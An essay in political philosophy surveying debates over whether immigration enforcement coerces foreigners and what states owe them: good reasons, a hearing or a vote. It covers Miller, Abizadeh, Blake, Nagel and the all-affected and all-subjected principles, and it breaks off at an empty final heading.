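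Abizadeh thinks that Hayek and Miller both confuse a threat with the force that would carry it out. A person who obeys the law avoids arrest but still faces the threat of arrest, and the threat is what coerces her. Every conditional threat, including a mugger's, is "hypothetical" in Miller's sense. The libertarian Ronald Hamowy had earlier objected that, on Hayek's view, a man who threatens to kill someone for buying from a certain shop does not coerce him as long as there are other shops.

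Under Hayek's other conditions, the secret order against the journalist would at least have counted as coercive, because it is aimed at her personally and she has no way of knowing what will trigger it. According to Abizadeh, Miller adopts only Hayek's condition about avoidability.

Miller had once made the same criticism of Hayek. Abizadeh quotes *Market, State and Community* (1989), where Miller wrote that Hayek's argument confuses coercion with imposing penalties on people who disobey. Miller thought that someone who obeys a rule to avoid the penalty can say "I have been coerced", and that the plainest evidence is that the threat changed their behaviour.

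This is embarrassing for Miller, but it settles less than Abizadeh suggests. Miller could have changed his mind in twenty years. And if changed behaviour is the evidence of coercion, the 1989 argument applies to a Mexican who stays at home because he is afraid of an American prison, but not to the Zambian, who would have stayed at home anyway. The argument is a good reason to reject the claim that preventive threats do not coerce people who have other options, though it leaves open whether they coerce people who were never tempted.

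Abizadeh also raises an objection about democracy at home. Most criminal laws forbid particular acts and otherwise leave people free to do as they like. If a state owes a democratic justification only for laws that compel specific acts or leave people with too few options, then a dictator could decree every law against murder, theft and assault without giving anyone a democratic complaint. Abizadeh calls this "a straightforward abandonment of democratic theory" and finds it hard to believe that Miller means it.

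Miller could answer that citizens are entitled to a say in the criminal law for some reason other than coercion. He suggests a possible reason in a later chapter, *Controlling Immigration in the Name of Self-Determination*, where he argues that many people value belonging to a group that governs itself, and that citizens take on shared obligations, such as military service. This would justify giving citizens a say over the law of murder. But if their say never depended on coercion, the difference between coercion and prevention matters much less than it seemed to in 2010. The difference would still block one argument for including foreigners, though it would no longer explain why citizens are included.

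### What if Jane threatens to kill Peter?

Abizadeh agrees that Jane does not coerce Peter when she refuses to eat Thai food with him. But he objects that the example leaves out force, which is what worries people about state coercion. In his version, Jane credibly threatens to kill Peter or lock him up if he goes to the Thai restaurant.

Peter can still eat anywhere else in town, and going without Thai food doesn't ruin his life. By Miller's test, Jane has therefore prevented him from doing one thing but has not coerced him. Very few people would accept that conclusion. Abizadeh's explanation, as in 2008, is that Jane is threatening to use Peter's body for purposes that are not his own.

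Applied strictly, the two tests give these results:

| Case | Threat of force? | Adequate options left? | Coercion for Miller? | Coercion for Abizadeh? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mugger demands cash | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Jane won't eat Thai food with Peter | No | Yes | No | No |
| Jane threatens to kill Peter if he eats Thai food | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The landowner threatens to have trespassers shot | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
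| Border guards turn back a refugee with nowhere else to go | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The two disagree only about cases where someone threatens force but leaves the other person with adequate options. Many would-be migrants are in this position, though the most desperate are not.

Abizadeh also seems to have the stronger argument about the landowner, at least for people who want to visit the island. James rejects Abizadeh's overall conclusion but agrees with him here, saying that denying that the armed guards coerce trespassers "rings hollow". James thinks critics should accept that laws of this kind are coercive and ask how far a law reaches.

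The case of people who have no interest in the island is less clear. Abizadeh cites Isaiah Berlin's point that if only obstacles to what we want could reduce our freedom, we could become freer by wanting less, and a prisoner could free himself by learning to love his cell. Miller might reply that the prisoner could easily change his mind, whereas hardly anyone will ever want to land on a remote Scottish island. Abizadeh answers that he is no more likely to develop a wish to murder someone, yet the law against murder still subjects him to coercion. This persuades only those who already agree that the law subjects people to coercion even if they would never want to murder anyone, and Miller's remark about things we would never consider doing suggests that he disagrees.

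Abizadeh handles the example of the neighbour least well. He says that a householder does not have to justify himself democratically each time he shuts the door, because democratic justification applies to making laws, not to each use of them. Sections 40 and 41 of the Criminal Code already allow people to use force against intruders. Nguyen and James both think this misses the point. James's reason is that Miller meant the house to stand for the state, so it doesn't help to say that the householder and his neighbour live under the same state's laws.

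James is right about that, but Abizadeh's answer also shows why the comparison with a house is so persuasive. A law that binds both men settles who owns the house and how much force the owner may use to defend it, and the neighbour can vote for the people who make that law. It is hard to find an equivalent law for a state and a would-be migrant. International law does recognise a state's right to police its borders, as Miller notes, but the migrant has had no comparable say in making it. Without a shared law, it is much less obvious that the state may use force against the migrant without giving him a say in the decision.

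### How states actually enforce their borders

Miller kept the distinction. In *Strangers in Our Midst* (2016), he again imagines a state with an impenetrable barrier and concludes that "closing borders is properly understood as preventative". In the later chapter, he writes that excluding someone is "not in normal cases a coercive act", although enforcing the exclusion may require coercion. He adds that a person can be subject to coercion without having any claim to join the group that decides on it, so he no longer rests his case on the distinction alone.

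Critics reply that states do not close their borders with impenetrable barriers. In *Dangerous Daydreams*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, the political theorist Edward Hall accepts for the sake of argument that such a barrier would coerce nobody. But he objects to Miller's use of it to show what closing a border "properly" is. Hall argues that most of what states do to close their borders is coercive, so Miller presents an unusual case as the essence of the practice.

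Gerver, Lown and Duell mention several methods that states use against migrants, including shooting at them, fining the airlines that carry them, paying foreign militias to stop them and paying foreign governments to detain them. They add that philosophers have largely ignored which of these methods a state may use. Hall divides the resulting suffering into "remote cruelty", which migrants meet on the way, and "proximate cruelty", which they meet once they arrive. Examples of proximate cruelty include detention in filthy conditions and, under a policy that the United States introduced in 2018, the removal of children from the adults travelling with them.

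Remote enforcement raises the problem of the secret order again. A state that pays a militia in another country has authorised force against people who may never learn who ordered it. Hall writes that such arrangements involve long chains of officials and private companies, through which governments hope to escape legal responsibility. A fine on an airline is a subtler case, because the airline refuses to let a passenger board for fear of the fine, and she may never meet an official of the state that kept her out. *Examining hidden coercion at state borders* treats these fines as hidden coercion and argues that they cannot be justified. Under Miller's test, the passenger has merely lost one option, and how she lost it doesn't matter.

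Mendoza (2020), in *Crimmigration and the Ethics of Migration*, argues that Miller's theory has harmful effects he may not have foreseen. "Crimmigration" means the merging of criminal law with immigration enforcement. Besides distinguishing coercion from prevention, Miller distinguishes denying people their human rights from deterring them from exercising those rights. For example, a woman without papers who has been robbed may not dare to report it if the police also enforce immigration law. On Miller's view, the state has deterred her from asking for police protection but has not denied it to her. Mendoza thinks the two distinctions together give "ideological cover" to crimmigration. The second resembles Hayek's argument about avoidable laws, because it implies that the woman keeps her right as long as she could use it and accept the consequences.

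These criticisms do not refute the distinction itself. Miller never denied that guards use coercion, and someone could agree with everything Hall says about detention and still think that a wall only prevents people from entering. Draper makes a similar point in writing about deportation. If nobody has a right to cross international borders, a border wall might not infringe anyone's rights, even presumptively. Deportation is different because officials seize a person and move her against her will, and she does not lose her right against such treatment by crossing a border.

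But the criticisms limit what Miller can show with his distinction between prevention and coercion. He wanted to show that existing states need not include foreigners in decisions about their borders, and existing states rely on guards, detention and deportation. If only the wall is free of coercion, his 2010 argument covers only a state that controls its border with a wall alone. Mendoza, whom Hall quotes, has suggested that a state could keep its enforcement within morally acceptable limits and tolerate some unauthorised entry. Such a state would be closer to the one Miller describes than any state that shoots at migrants.

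### Is independence anything more than having enough options?

Raz listed independence and an adequate range of options as separate conditions of autonomy. Abizadeh accuses Miller of reducing the first to the second. If preventing someone from doing something invades her independence only when too few options remain, he argues, independence is no longer a separate condition.

This is not quite fair to Miller, who does seem to have an idea of independence, as freedom from being steered into a particular act. Suppose a mugger takes ten dollars from a rich man at knifepoint. The man has as many options in life as before, yet Miller would surely say that the mugger coerced him. The reason must be that the mugger decided what the man would do next. Abizadeh understands independence at least partly as freedom from threats against one's body.

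Each idea has trouble with some cases. Miller's depends on distinguishing compelling someone to do something from preventing her from doing something, and many rules do both. The same rule can be written as "Drivers must wear seat belts", which compels a specific act, or as "Nobody may drive without a seat belt", which only forbids one. We can tell whether the rule compels people only by asking how much else they can still do, which leads back to counting options. Miller's idea also gives the wrong answer when Jane threatens to kill Peter.

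Abizadeh's 2008 article counts a physical barrier to someone's movement as physical force, so even Miller's imaginary barrier coerces everyone outside it. But Abizadeh's reason for caring about force, that it uses a person's body for someone else's purposes, does not fit a wall around a country. A prison cell arguably uses a person's body this way, since it keeps the body where the jailer wants it. A wall around one country leaves a person free to go anywhere else in the world, and it is difficult to see how it uses her body at all. On this point Miller's view seems closer to the truth.

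Nguyen notes that neither of them explicitly defines independence, and suggests that any credible threat invades it by changing the conditions under which a person chooses. That can't be right as it stands, because Jane's refusal to eat Thai food also changes the conditions under which Peter chooses, and nobody in the debate thinks she has invaded his independence.

Abizadeh relies most on the example of a slave with a generous master. In his 2010 reply, the slave becomes a happy servant. She doesn't want to leave, but her master will beat her if she tries. Most people would agree that she lacks independence, but the threat of a beating may not be the whole reason. The master also has power over nearly everything in her life and could withdraw her other options whenever he liked. Abizadeh himself says that his idea of independence is close to what Pettit and other republican philosophers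 call non-domination. If the servant lacks independence because of her master's general power over her, we can infer little from her case about the landowner, who controls only whether a stranger may stand on his island. A closed border is somewhere between the two, because it usually governs only one thing in a foreigner's life, but that may be whether she can live with her husband.

Another response is to deny that coercion is inherently suspect. *Coercion, Prevention and the Nature of Autonomy* points out that Miller and Abizadeh both start with an individual and treat coercion as something the state does to her from outside, which then needs a special justification. Immanuel Kant instead held that an action is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law, and that the authority to coerce people who violate that freedom is part of what right means. For a Kantian,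 it would not matter much whether a border coerces people or only prevents them from entering. The question would be whether the exclusion is compatible with everyone's freedom, presumably including that of the person outside.

Most people's reactions to cases do suggest that something besides force and options is involved. Suppose the Thai restaurant has been poisoning its customers, and the city closes it and threatens to arrest anyone who goes in. Peter loses exactly what he lost when Jane threatened to lock him up, and he faces the same kind of force. Yet the city does not seem to have subjected him to its will as Jane did. One explanation, which Abizadeh would give, is that Peter can vote in city elections. Another is that the city had a good reason and Jane had none. A would-be migrant has no vote but may well face a rule with good reasons behind it, so the two explanations lead to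 different conclusions about her.

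## Does being coerced entitle a person to a say, or only to good reasons?

Several philosophers accept that border control coerces foreigners but deny that this gives foreigners a right to help decide the rules. They dispute Abizadeh's first premise, that a state owes a democratic justification to everyone it subjects to coercive power. Some think good reasons are enough. Others think a state need only respect foreigners' basic rights, or that a rule can be undemocratic without wronging anybody.

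Three cases are useful for testing these views:

- A Canadian spends a week in Spain, where the police will arrest her if she breaks Spanish law.
- A man who arrived in the country that morning tries to snatch a woman's bag, and a police officer wrestles him to the ground.
- A colonial power governs a people that has no part in choosing its rulers.

None of these people can vote for the government that coerces them. Hardly anyone thinks that the tourist should therefore be able to vote in Spanish elections, or that the robber should have had a say in whether the police could stop him. But most people now think that colonised peoples were entitled to govern themselves. If coercion alone gave people a right to a say, all three would have it. Abizadeh's critics, conversely, need to explain why the colonised people have a claim that the would-be migrant lacks.

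### Reasons that a foreigner could accept

Abizadeh took the autonomy principle from Michael Blake, who drew a more modest conclusion from it. In *Distributive Justice, State Coercion, and Autonomy* (2001), Blake also holds that coercion needs a justification that the person coerced could accept. But he means hypothetical justification, so the state does not have to ask her.

Blake was writing about the distribution of wealth, not voting. He argued that a state imposes on its citizens a system of property, contract and tax law that largely determines who gets what, so it must be able to justify the resulting inequalities to the citizens who have least. It does not impose that system on people abroad, so it does not have to justify to them why they have less than its citizens. Border guards do coerce a would-be immigrant, and the state must justify that too. But Blake thinks each kind of coercion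 needs its own justification, so the state's reason for keeping her out does not also have to justify her having less money than the people inside.

A duty to give good reasons can still demand a lot of a state. Blake (2013), in *Immigration, Jurisdiction, and Exclusion*, argues that a state that uses force against would-be immigrants must justify its right to do so in a way that respects everyone's moral equality. He proposes that anyone who enters a country gives the people there a new duty to protect her rights through their police, courts and taxes. They may decline that duty if her rights are safe where she is. This reason could justify excluding a Frenchman who wants a house by the sea, but not a woman whose government is trying to kill her.

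The tourist and the robber are easy cases for Blake. Spanish law protects the tourist as well as restraining her, and a robber can hardly object to a rule that protects his own belongings. The colonised people are a harder case, because a colonial government might make laws so fair that nobody could object to their content. Blake could answer that people who will spend their whole lives under a government have a decisive reason to insist on a vote, and so could not reasonably accept a system that denied them one. On this view, hypothetical justification sometimes requires an actual vote. Blake and Abizadeh would then disagree about whether a would-be migrant also has a strong enough reason to insist on a vote.

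Practical Ethics' *So what if I would agree* (2013) sets out the philosopher Michael Huemer's objection to justifying force by imaginary agreement. He doubts that reasonable people would agree on the basic principles of government any more readily than on the correct religion. Even if they would, he argues, this would not justify coercing actual people who have made no such agreement. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious man because he would agree if she could ask him, but if he is awake, she has to ask him and stop if he refuses.

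Abizadeh cannot use this objection without damaging his own position. It seems to help him, because would-be migrants can be asked for their consent. But it also applies to a citizen who votes against a law and loses, since she has not agreed to it either. Huemer rejects the authority of all governments, including democratic ones.

A better argument for Abizadeh starts from inequality. In *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion*, Lovett (2024) argues that coercion is objectionable because it gives one person more power over another than the other has in return, and so creates a relationship of subordination, like that of a master to a slave. Good reasons do not remove this inequality, since a master who can justify every order still has the same power over the slave. Letting would-be migrants participate could reduce it, at least if enough of them took part to influence the result. But the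 argument would apply unevenly to borders. Two equally powerful neighbours that exclude each other's citizens have similar power over one another, while a poor country's right to exclude Americans does little to balance the power that the United States has over its people.

### Rules that a state does not make in foreigners' name

In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), Thomas Nagel argued that coercion does not by itself create a claim to a full justification. A state also makes laws in its citizens' name and expects them to accept and help uphold those laws, even when no police officer is watching. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018), a set of course notes, quotes Nagel as calling this a "dual role", since each member is both subject to the law and one of the people for whom the state claims to act. Because the state demands this cooperation, it must explain to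 its citizens why they should accept the inequalities that its laws produce.

Nagel thought that foreigners are in a different position because immigration rules are "simply enforced against the nationals of other states". The state doesn't ask foreigners to regard the rules as their own, so it doesn't have to explain to them why they should. It only has to respect the basic human rights that people have whether or not they share a government. Like Blake, Nagel was writing about distributive justice. But if, on his view, a state doesn't even have to show foreigners that it gave their interests equal weight, it is hard to see why it would have to let them vote.

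The philosopher A. J. Julius replied that Nagel's view rewards a state for ruling people without claiming to speak for them. Suppose one colonial governor says he rules for the good of the local people and expects them to respect his laws, while another says openly that he is there for the profits and expects only fear. On Nagel's view, the first governor owes the people a justification for the inequalities he imposes, but the second need only respect their basic rights. A governor could therefore owe the people less by dropping the pretence that he governs for them.

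Nagel had considered colonial rule in a footnote. He thought a colonial government normally expects people to uphold its laws and claims that these laws serve their interests, so in a sense it rules in their name. His defenders add that states almost always tell the people they rule that they have a duty to obey. This probably answers the objection for most real colonies. But it would still follow, oddly, that of two governments that both respect basic rights, the more cynical one owes its subjects less.

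It is also debatable whether a state merely enforces immigration law against foreigners. A wall blocks people without demanding their obedience, but states also make unauthorised entry an offence, try people for it and call them lawbreakers. A judge who punishes a woman for entering illegally seems to assume that she had a duty to obey the law, which Nagel thought the state does not ask of her.

Enforcement through airlines fits his description better. In *Authority and Coercion Beyond the State*, Beckman (2024) accepts that fines on airlines coerce migrants, but he rejects the arguments that the fines are illegitimate because they coerce migrants or because they subject them to an unjustified claim to authority. A state that fines an airline does seem to give orders to the airline and not to the passenger. But if Nagel is right that a state owes more to the people it addresses, governments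 have a further reason to use middlemen to keep migrants out without addressing them, which is Julius's worry again.

Another difficulty is that Nagel's test is all-or-nothing. In *Nagel's Atlas*, a blog post about Julius's paper, Harry (2005) notes that Julius shares Nagel's basic assumptions but concludes that the demands of justice are global. In the comments, Chris Bertram calls it "silly" that, on Nagel's view, global justice would apply from the first morning of a world state but not at all the day before. He reads Julius as offering a gradual alternative, in which people in different countries owe each other more as they cooperate more. Another commenter, James Wimberley, mentions the European Union law that entitles him to live in Spain. It binds the Spanish courts and parliament, though the EU is not a state. Blanco Brotons, in *Coercion and the Limits of Justice*, rejects both Nagel's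 and Blake's arguments and doubts that coercion is the right test of where distributive justice applies.

Some governments provide less than Nagel's minimum. Schmid (2022), in *Saving Migrants' Basic Human Rights from Sovereign Rule*, argues that states cannot legitimately enforce their borders while they claim total control over who may cross, because that claim leads them to give too little weight to migrants' basic human rights. One could deny foreigners any say over immigration policy and still conclude that existing borders fail to meet Nagel's minimum.

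### Does anyone have a right to keep foreigners out?

Ben Saunders argued in 2011 that coercion does not entitle a person to a democratic justification, and that democracy gives no practical guidance until we also consider people's rights. If three thieves and their victim vote on who should have her bag, she keeps her right to it even if she is outvoted. Rights help settle which matters are open to a vote.

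This changes what the border dispute is about. If people have a right to move to another country, its citizens are not entitled to exclude them, even if a worldwide vote favored exclusion. If citizens instead have a clear right to exclude newcomers, they might not need anyone's permission to use it. In either case, we could not infer who should decide from the fact that border guards coerce people.

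Wellman (2011), in *The Democratic Case for Open Borders*, also questions the idea that political coercion is legitimate only if everyone coerced has democratic control over it. The robber seems to be a clear counterexample. Abizadeh could say of a local robber, as he said of Miller's neighbour, that he can vote for the people who make the law against robbery. But this robber arrived the same morning and cannot vote. The police may still stop him, and it would be strange for him to complain that nobody had consulted him. In a passage that James quotes, the philosopher Allen Buchanan gives as a reason that "we do not have a right not to be coerced" to do what justice already requires of us.

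Abizadeh's best reply is to limit his premise. The robber has no plausible claim to the bag, so there is nothing to deliberate about. It is far less clear that a woman who crosses a border to look for work is taking something that belongs to somebody else. People disagree about that, and someone has to settle the disagreement. If one side always settles it and enforces its answer with guns, the other side has a complaint that the robber does not. The reply works only if the right to exclude foreigners is more doubtful than the right to keep one's bag, so Abizadeh's opponents have looked for a firm basis for the right to exclude.

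Wellman bases a state's right to exclude foreigners on freedom of association. He argues that legitimate states have a right to govern themselves, that this includes the freedom to choose their associates, and that they lack this freedom unless they can refuse. His examples are that a woman may turn down a suitor and that no country may force another to merge with it. Uwe Steinhoff, another critic of Abizadeh, defends a similar right in *Freedom, Culture, and the Right to Exclude*. He argues that individuals can exercise their freedom of association together, and that under certain conditions this gives them a legitimate claim to the territory where they pursue their common aims.

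Abizadeh has two answers. First, he accepts that freedom of association protects people from being forced into an association, but he denies that it permits them to use force to prevent an unwelcome one. The woman may refuse to marry her suitor, but that doesn't allow her to keep him out of her town. Second, a citizen may refuse to befriend a newcomer, but a border guard also keeps her away from other citizens who would gladly employ or marry her.

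His second answer is that Wellman has chosen the wrong group, because the right to self-government belongs to everyone subject to the power in question. This is less persuasive because it relies on the principle that Wellman disputes. Vinx (2015), in *Does Freedom of Association Justify Restrictions on Immigration?*, avoids this problem by arguing that Wellman relies on an account of collective rights that does not apply to states. One difference between a state and a private club is that most citizens never joined, and they cannot easily resign when the other members refuse to admit someone they love.

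The other possible basis is territory. Wellman asks whether a state's claim to limit immigration differs from a landowner's claim to her land. Abizadeh replies that property laws also need a democratic justification to the people subject to them, so the comparison only moves the question from immigration laws to property laws. Lægaard (2013), in *Territorial Rights, Political Association, and Immigration*, notes that liberals usually base a state's rights over territory on its legitimacy, which in turn depends on how well it protects individual rights and freedoms. A state that relies on this argument cannot show that its power over foreigners is legitimate just by citing its territory. It first has to say whose rights count, because counting only residents' rights would exclude foreigners from the start.

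### People who can leave

James proposes a narrower version of Abizadeh's premise. He thinks a state owes a democratic process only to people who come under its power "non-autonomously" and for an indefinite period.

To show why duration matters, James imagines a pregnant woman from Ontario who visits Colombia, where, when he wrote, abortion was a crime in most circumstances. She is subject to that law while she is there, but she can fly home, whereas most women who live in Colombia have jobs and families there and cannot easily leave. Democratic participation is a continuing form of justification, because voters can return to a law and change it, so it suits people who live under a continuing power. This explains well why the colonised people should have a vote and the tourist should not.

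James uses Raz's three conditions to decide whether a foreigner has come under a border law autonomously. If she enjoys all three in her own country, she chose freely to approach another country's border. He compares French people who want cheap beach houses in Côte d'Ivoire with the Jewish refugees on the *St. Louis*, the ship that Cuba and the United States turned away in 1939. Abizadeh's principle implies that Côte d'Ivoire owes the French house-hunters a democratic process, but James thinks it owes them very little.

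He suggests three levels of justification for different foreigners:

- Visitors from rich democracies can consent to a country's rules by coming, and need little further justification.
- Refugees who are only temporarily under a state's power are owed strong reasons that treat them as free and equal.
- Immigrants and long-term refugees should be able to take part democratically.

James grants the last group more than Miller does. Miller wrote in 2016 that a state need not include immigrants on equal terms with people born there, because the immigrants came voluntarily.

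James says that border coercion should normally last only a short while. That is true of an argument at a checkpoint, but the ban the guard enforces may last for decades. Suppose a poor woman cannot join her husband abroad for the next thirty years. Her exclusion is indefinite, and because her options at home are so limited, it is not autonomous on James's own account. She seems to meet both of his conditions for a vote, though he would entitle her only to reasons. He could reply that the ban applies to her only when she takes steps to enter, but she may keep applying for all thirty years.

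His idea of choice raises a similar doubt. The French house-hunters choose to approach the border, but not the rules they find there. If a gang charges a toll on a road, a driver who could have stayed at home still hasn't agreed to it. Being able to avoid a rule may lower the stakes for someone, but it doesn't show that she has accepted it.

People on short stays can also be subject to a great deal of power. Sager argues in *Political rights, republican freedom, and temporary workers* that temporary residents, unauthorised migrants and some citizens living abroad need political rights to protect them from domination, as permanent residents do. A fruit picker on a six-month visa may lose her right to stay if her employer dismisses her. She can go home, like the tourist, but the threat of having to leave makes her afraid to complain. If domination is what matters, she has a much stronger case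 for political rights than a tourist does, even though both stays are temporary.

### Can a border be undemocratic without being wrong?

Steinhoff instead argues that even if a border regime needed foreigners' participation to be "democratically legitimate", nothing of moral importance would follow. In his view, a rule's democratic illegitimacy does not even suggest that enforcing it is wrong or violates anyone's rights. For example, a doctor who chooses which patient receives a kidney does not hold an election among the patients. One could call her decision democratically illegitimate, but this would not give the patients a reason to object.

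Steinhoff considers replies from Maxime Lepoutre and from Abizadeh and rejects both. Still, the objection has less force against the people Abizadeh was addressing, who are already committed democrats. They believe that a government wrongs its own citizens if it rules them without giving them a part in the process. Since they think democratic illegitimacy matters morally, they need to explain why it stops mattering at the border.

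Steinhoff could answer that these democrats are wrong about their own country too, and that dictatorship may be bad only because dictators jail their critics and steal from the public. But suppose the colonised people's foreign rulers are honest, respect everyone's rights and govern more competently than a local parliament would. Many of us would still think the people have a legitimate complaint about who rules them.

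Illegitimacy may also matter because of what it allows other people to do. In *Rescue missions in the Mediterranean*, Sandven and Scherz discuss European states that have tried to prosecute people for rescuing migrants at sea. They hold that a person has a weighty reason to comply with even an unjust decision if it comes from a legitimate source. Without that legitimacy, she lacks this reason and may be justified in refusing to comply or in resisting. On this view, the legitimacy of the EU's border regime matters a great deal to a ship's captain, whether or not its policies are just. But the reply succeeds only if excluding foreigners from the process removes the regime's authority, and a critic can deny that.

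James denies it by drawing on Buchanan, who separates a state's right to make and enforce laws from the duty of the people under those laws to obey. According to Buchanan, a state earns the right by upholding justice and human rights, but people acquire the duty only in a democracy, where they owe it to one another because each of them has an equal say. If we apply this to borders, a guard might be justified in stopping a migrant even though she has no duty to turn back and would do nothing wrong by trying to slip past him.

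This avoids a result of Abizadeh's account that James finds implausible. James argues that if every closed border is illegitimate, then anyone, including the French house-hunters in Côte d'Ivoire, may ignore or resist any border law. He prefers the view of Javier Hidalgo, who defends resistance only to unjust immigration laws, such as those that keep out people whose human rights are at risk and whose admission would not significantly harm anyone. But Abizadeh need not accept the result, because he concedes that border coercion may sometimes be legitimate without being democratically legitimate.

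Buchanan holds that legitimacy requires democratic authorisation where the institutions for it are available. James infers that there is no need for a global demos until a global state exists, and by then there would be no immigration left to control. But some smaller institutions, such as the joint body Abizadeh suggests for the United States and Mexico, could be set up without a world government. If the two countries could create such a body and either refuses, the absence of suitable institutions is a weak excuse for denying the other country's citizens a say.

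### From nothing to a vote

The answers to what a state owes a foreigner whom it coerces form a range. Here they are applied to a woman who wants to join her husband abroad:

| What the state owes her | What this requires | Who comes closest to it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Officials may treat her as they like | None of these philosophers |
| Respect for basic rights | They may not shoot her or return her to persecution | Nagel |
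| Reasons | The rule must be one that she could reasonably accept | Blake; James, for refugees |
| A hearing | She or her representatives can challenge the rule, and officials must answer before they decide | Abizadeh, for foreigners with less at stake |
| A vote | She shares in the power to make the rule | Abizadeh, in some form, for those with more at stake; James, only after she has settled there |

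The critics have mostly argued against giving foreigners a vote, and most of their arguments do not apply to a hearing. Officials who decide on their own what a foreigner could accept may get it wrong. Suppose they require her husband to prove a steady income with payslips, a rule that seems reasonable to people with office jobs. She might tell them that he is a fisherman who sells his catch for cash. They could still keep the requirement, but they would have to explain why. Such a hearing does not need a worldwide electorate or let foreigners outvote citizens. But it gives her no power if the officials listen and change nothing, so Abizadeh would not consider it enough for someone whose whole life depends on the rule.

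Even the tourist and the robber have a claim to be heard. If the Spanish police arrest the tourist, she can put her case to a judge, though she has no vote in Spain. The robber gets a trial too. These hearings decide whether they broke the law, and neither can use them to demand a different law. But states already accept that they should listen to a foreigner before locking her up, so it would be odd if they never had to listen to her before making a rule that keeps her from her husband.

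## Which foreigners count as subject to a state's power?

A state's power over foreigners is obvious when its border guards turn someone back, but it is often harder to trace. A dam may dry up a river in the next country, a terrorism law may be meant to bind people who have never heard of it, and a government may order its agents to seize someone whom none of its laws mention. Before asking whether a state owes such people reasons, a hearing or a vote, we need to know which of them have a claim to be included. Under the all-affected principle, that depends on whether the state affects their interests, and under the all-subjected principle, on whether they are under its power or law.

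### Everyone whose interests a decision affects

In 1970 the political scientist Robert Dahl thought the all-affected principle was probably the best general rule of inclusion anyone would find, but he soon worried about where it led. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his own people should be able to vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them. The remark appears in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem*, edited by Bowman (2022), a collection of papers on who belongs to the demos.

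The philosopher Robert Goodin accepted the conclusion that troubled Dahl. He argued in 2007 that the principle has to include everyone a decision could affect, because including only those it does affect would be circular. Suppose a country votes on whether to build a dam that would ruin farmers downstream, across the border. If it votes no, nothing happens to the farmers, so it seems they had no claim to vote, but if it votes yes, they did have one. Who should have voted then depends on the result, and the result depends on who votes.

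But whoever writes the ballot can change whom it could affect. The country might leave the dam off the ballot, or never offer voters the option of sharing the water. Goodin therefore included every interest that might be affected by "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda" (quoted in Andrić 2020, *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?*). He concluded that, at least in principle, almost everyone in the world should have a vote on almost everything.

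The usual objection is that being affected is too common to entitle someone to a vote. As the philosopher Nancy Fraser put it, everyone is affected by everything. Andrić adds that on Goodin's version, a state would have a duty to include foreigners even if it passed no laws, because it could have passed laws that affected them.

In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), Goodin suspects that people who resist a wider electorate are protecting a privilege, like the middle-class Britons who won the vote in the 1830s and then lost interest in extending it to anyone else. He may be right about their motives, but a better reason to worry about a wider electorate is that the people with the most at stake lose their influence if everyone votes on everything. The farmers below the dam, for example, would be a few thousand voters among several billion.

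Random votes cancel out only roughly, which weakens the reply that including too many people does no harm because those with nothing at stake will stay at home or vote at random. Suppose 2,000 farmers all vote against the dam and 50 million indifferent people toss a coin. One side will typically lead among the coin-tossers by several thousand votes, so the farmers will lose almost four times in ten. Real voters with nothing at stake may do worse than toss coins, because they may follow a party or a prejudice.

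Another reply is to give people votes in proportion to their stakes. Goodin points out that someone would have to measure the stakes, and that people would exaggerate them if asked.

He also explains why these difficulties once mattered less. People who live near one another usually deal with each other more often, more deeply, more predictably and over a wider range of matters than people who live far apart. In Japan just before Commodore Perry's ships arrived, the government's decisions hardly affected anyone abroad, and its laws applied only to people in Japan, so both principles would have picked out the same people. They have come to pick out different people as trade, weapons and laws have reached further across borders.

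### Three ways of being subject

The all-subjected principle draws on Rousseau and Kant's idea that free people make the laws they live under. In a paper in Bowman's collection, Goodin and the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius define the principle as the view that all and only the people who would be subject to a law should have a vote on whether to enact it.

The all-subjected principle can exclude people with a great deal at stake when it is applied to one law at a time. A law against dumping chemicals in a river restricts factory owners, but it also affects the people who drink the water. Both groups get a vote under the all-affected principle, but it is unclear how the drinkers would get one under the all-subjected principle, which gives a vote to the owners. Goodin and Arrhenius call this a serious embarrassment. Supporters of the all-subjected principle could answer that the law would also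 bind the drinkers if they opened a factory, but that is a strange reason to give them a vote, since their stake comes from drinking the water.

Supporters nevertheless like the principle because it seems to pick out roughly the people who can already vote. Whether it really does so depends on what "subject" means:

- On the coercion version, a person is subject if the state coerces her or exposes her to coercion.
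- On the legal-claim version, she is subject if a law claims to bind her and the state's courts could in principle try her for breaking it.
- On the authority version, she is subject if she stands under the state's legal authority in fact, whatever its laws claim.

Jeremy Bentham gave an early form of the coercion version in 1786, when he wrote that a person is subject to a sovereign only as far as the sovereign has the physical power to hurt him. Abizadeh's version is broader, since for him an authorisation to use force is enough. On either version, people outside a state's borders can be subject to its power. Goodin and Arrhenius imagine an Australian who runs a betting website based in Sweden after Sweden has banned such sites. The Swedish police may be unable to jail him, but they can shut down his business.

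### Laws that claim to bind people abroad

Goodin defended the legal-claim reading of the principle in 2016, and he and Arrhenius later examined it in detail. They treat a person as subject to a law if she would be "liable" to prosecution for breaking it, meaning that she would be legally answerable even if nobody is likely to prosecute her. For example, the Obama administration announced in 2012 that it would not prosecute or expel certain people whose parents had brought them to the United States illegally as children. Immigration law still applied to them, and a later government could change the policy.

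How many foreigners are subject to a state's power depends partly on how one reads its laws. For example, a Swedish ban on running a betting website while living in Sweden can be read in two ways. On a narrow reading, it tells people who live in Sweden not to run such a site, so it requires nothing of an Australian in Sydney. On a wide reading, it tells everyone in the world not to live in Sweden and run a betting site at the same time. On that reading, the Australian is subject to the ban and should have a vote, even though he obeys it without trying.

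Supporters of the principle prefer the narrow reading, because the wide one would give everyone a vote on every country's laws. Goodin and Arrhenius object that this reasoning is circular, because supporters recommend the principle on the ground that it matches existing electorates, then choose the meaning of "subject" to make it match.

The narrow reading also produces odd results if applied to everything in a law. For example, people who never drive would have no vote on a law requiring drivers to wear seat belts. Goodin and Arrhenius therefore consider a mixture, which reads a law narrowly on where it applies and widely on what it forbids. Everyone in Sweden would then be subject to the betting ban, even those with no interest in betting, but people in Sydney would not. This mixture comes closest to present practice, but it does not help when a law is explicitly written to apply everywhere.

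### Can a state have authority over people abroad?

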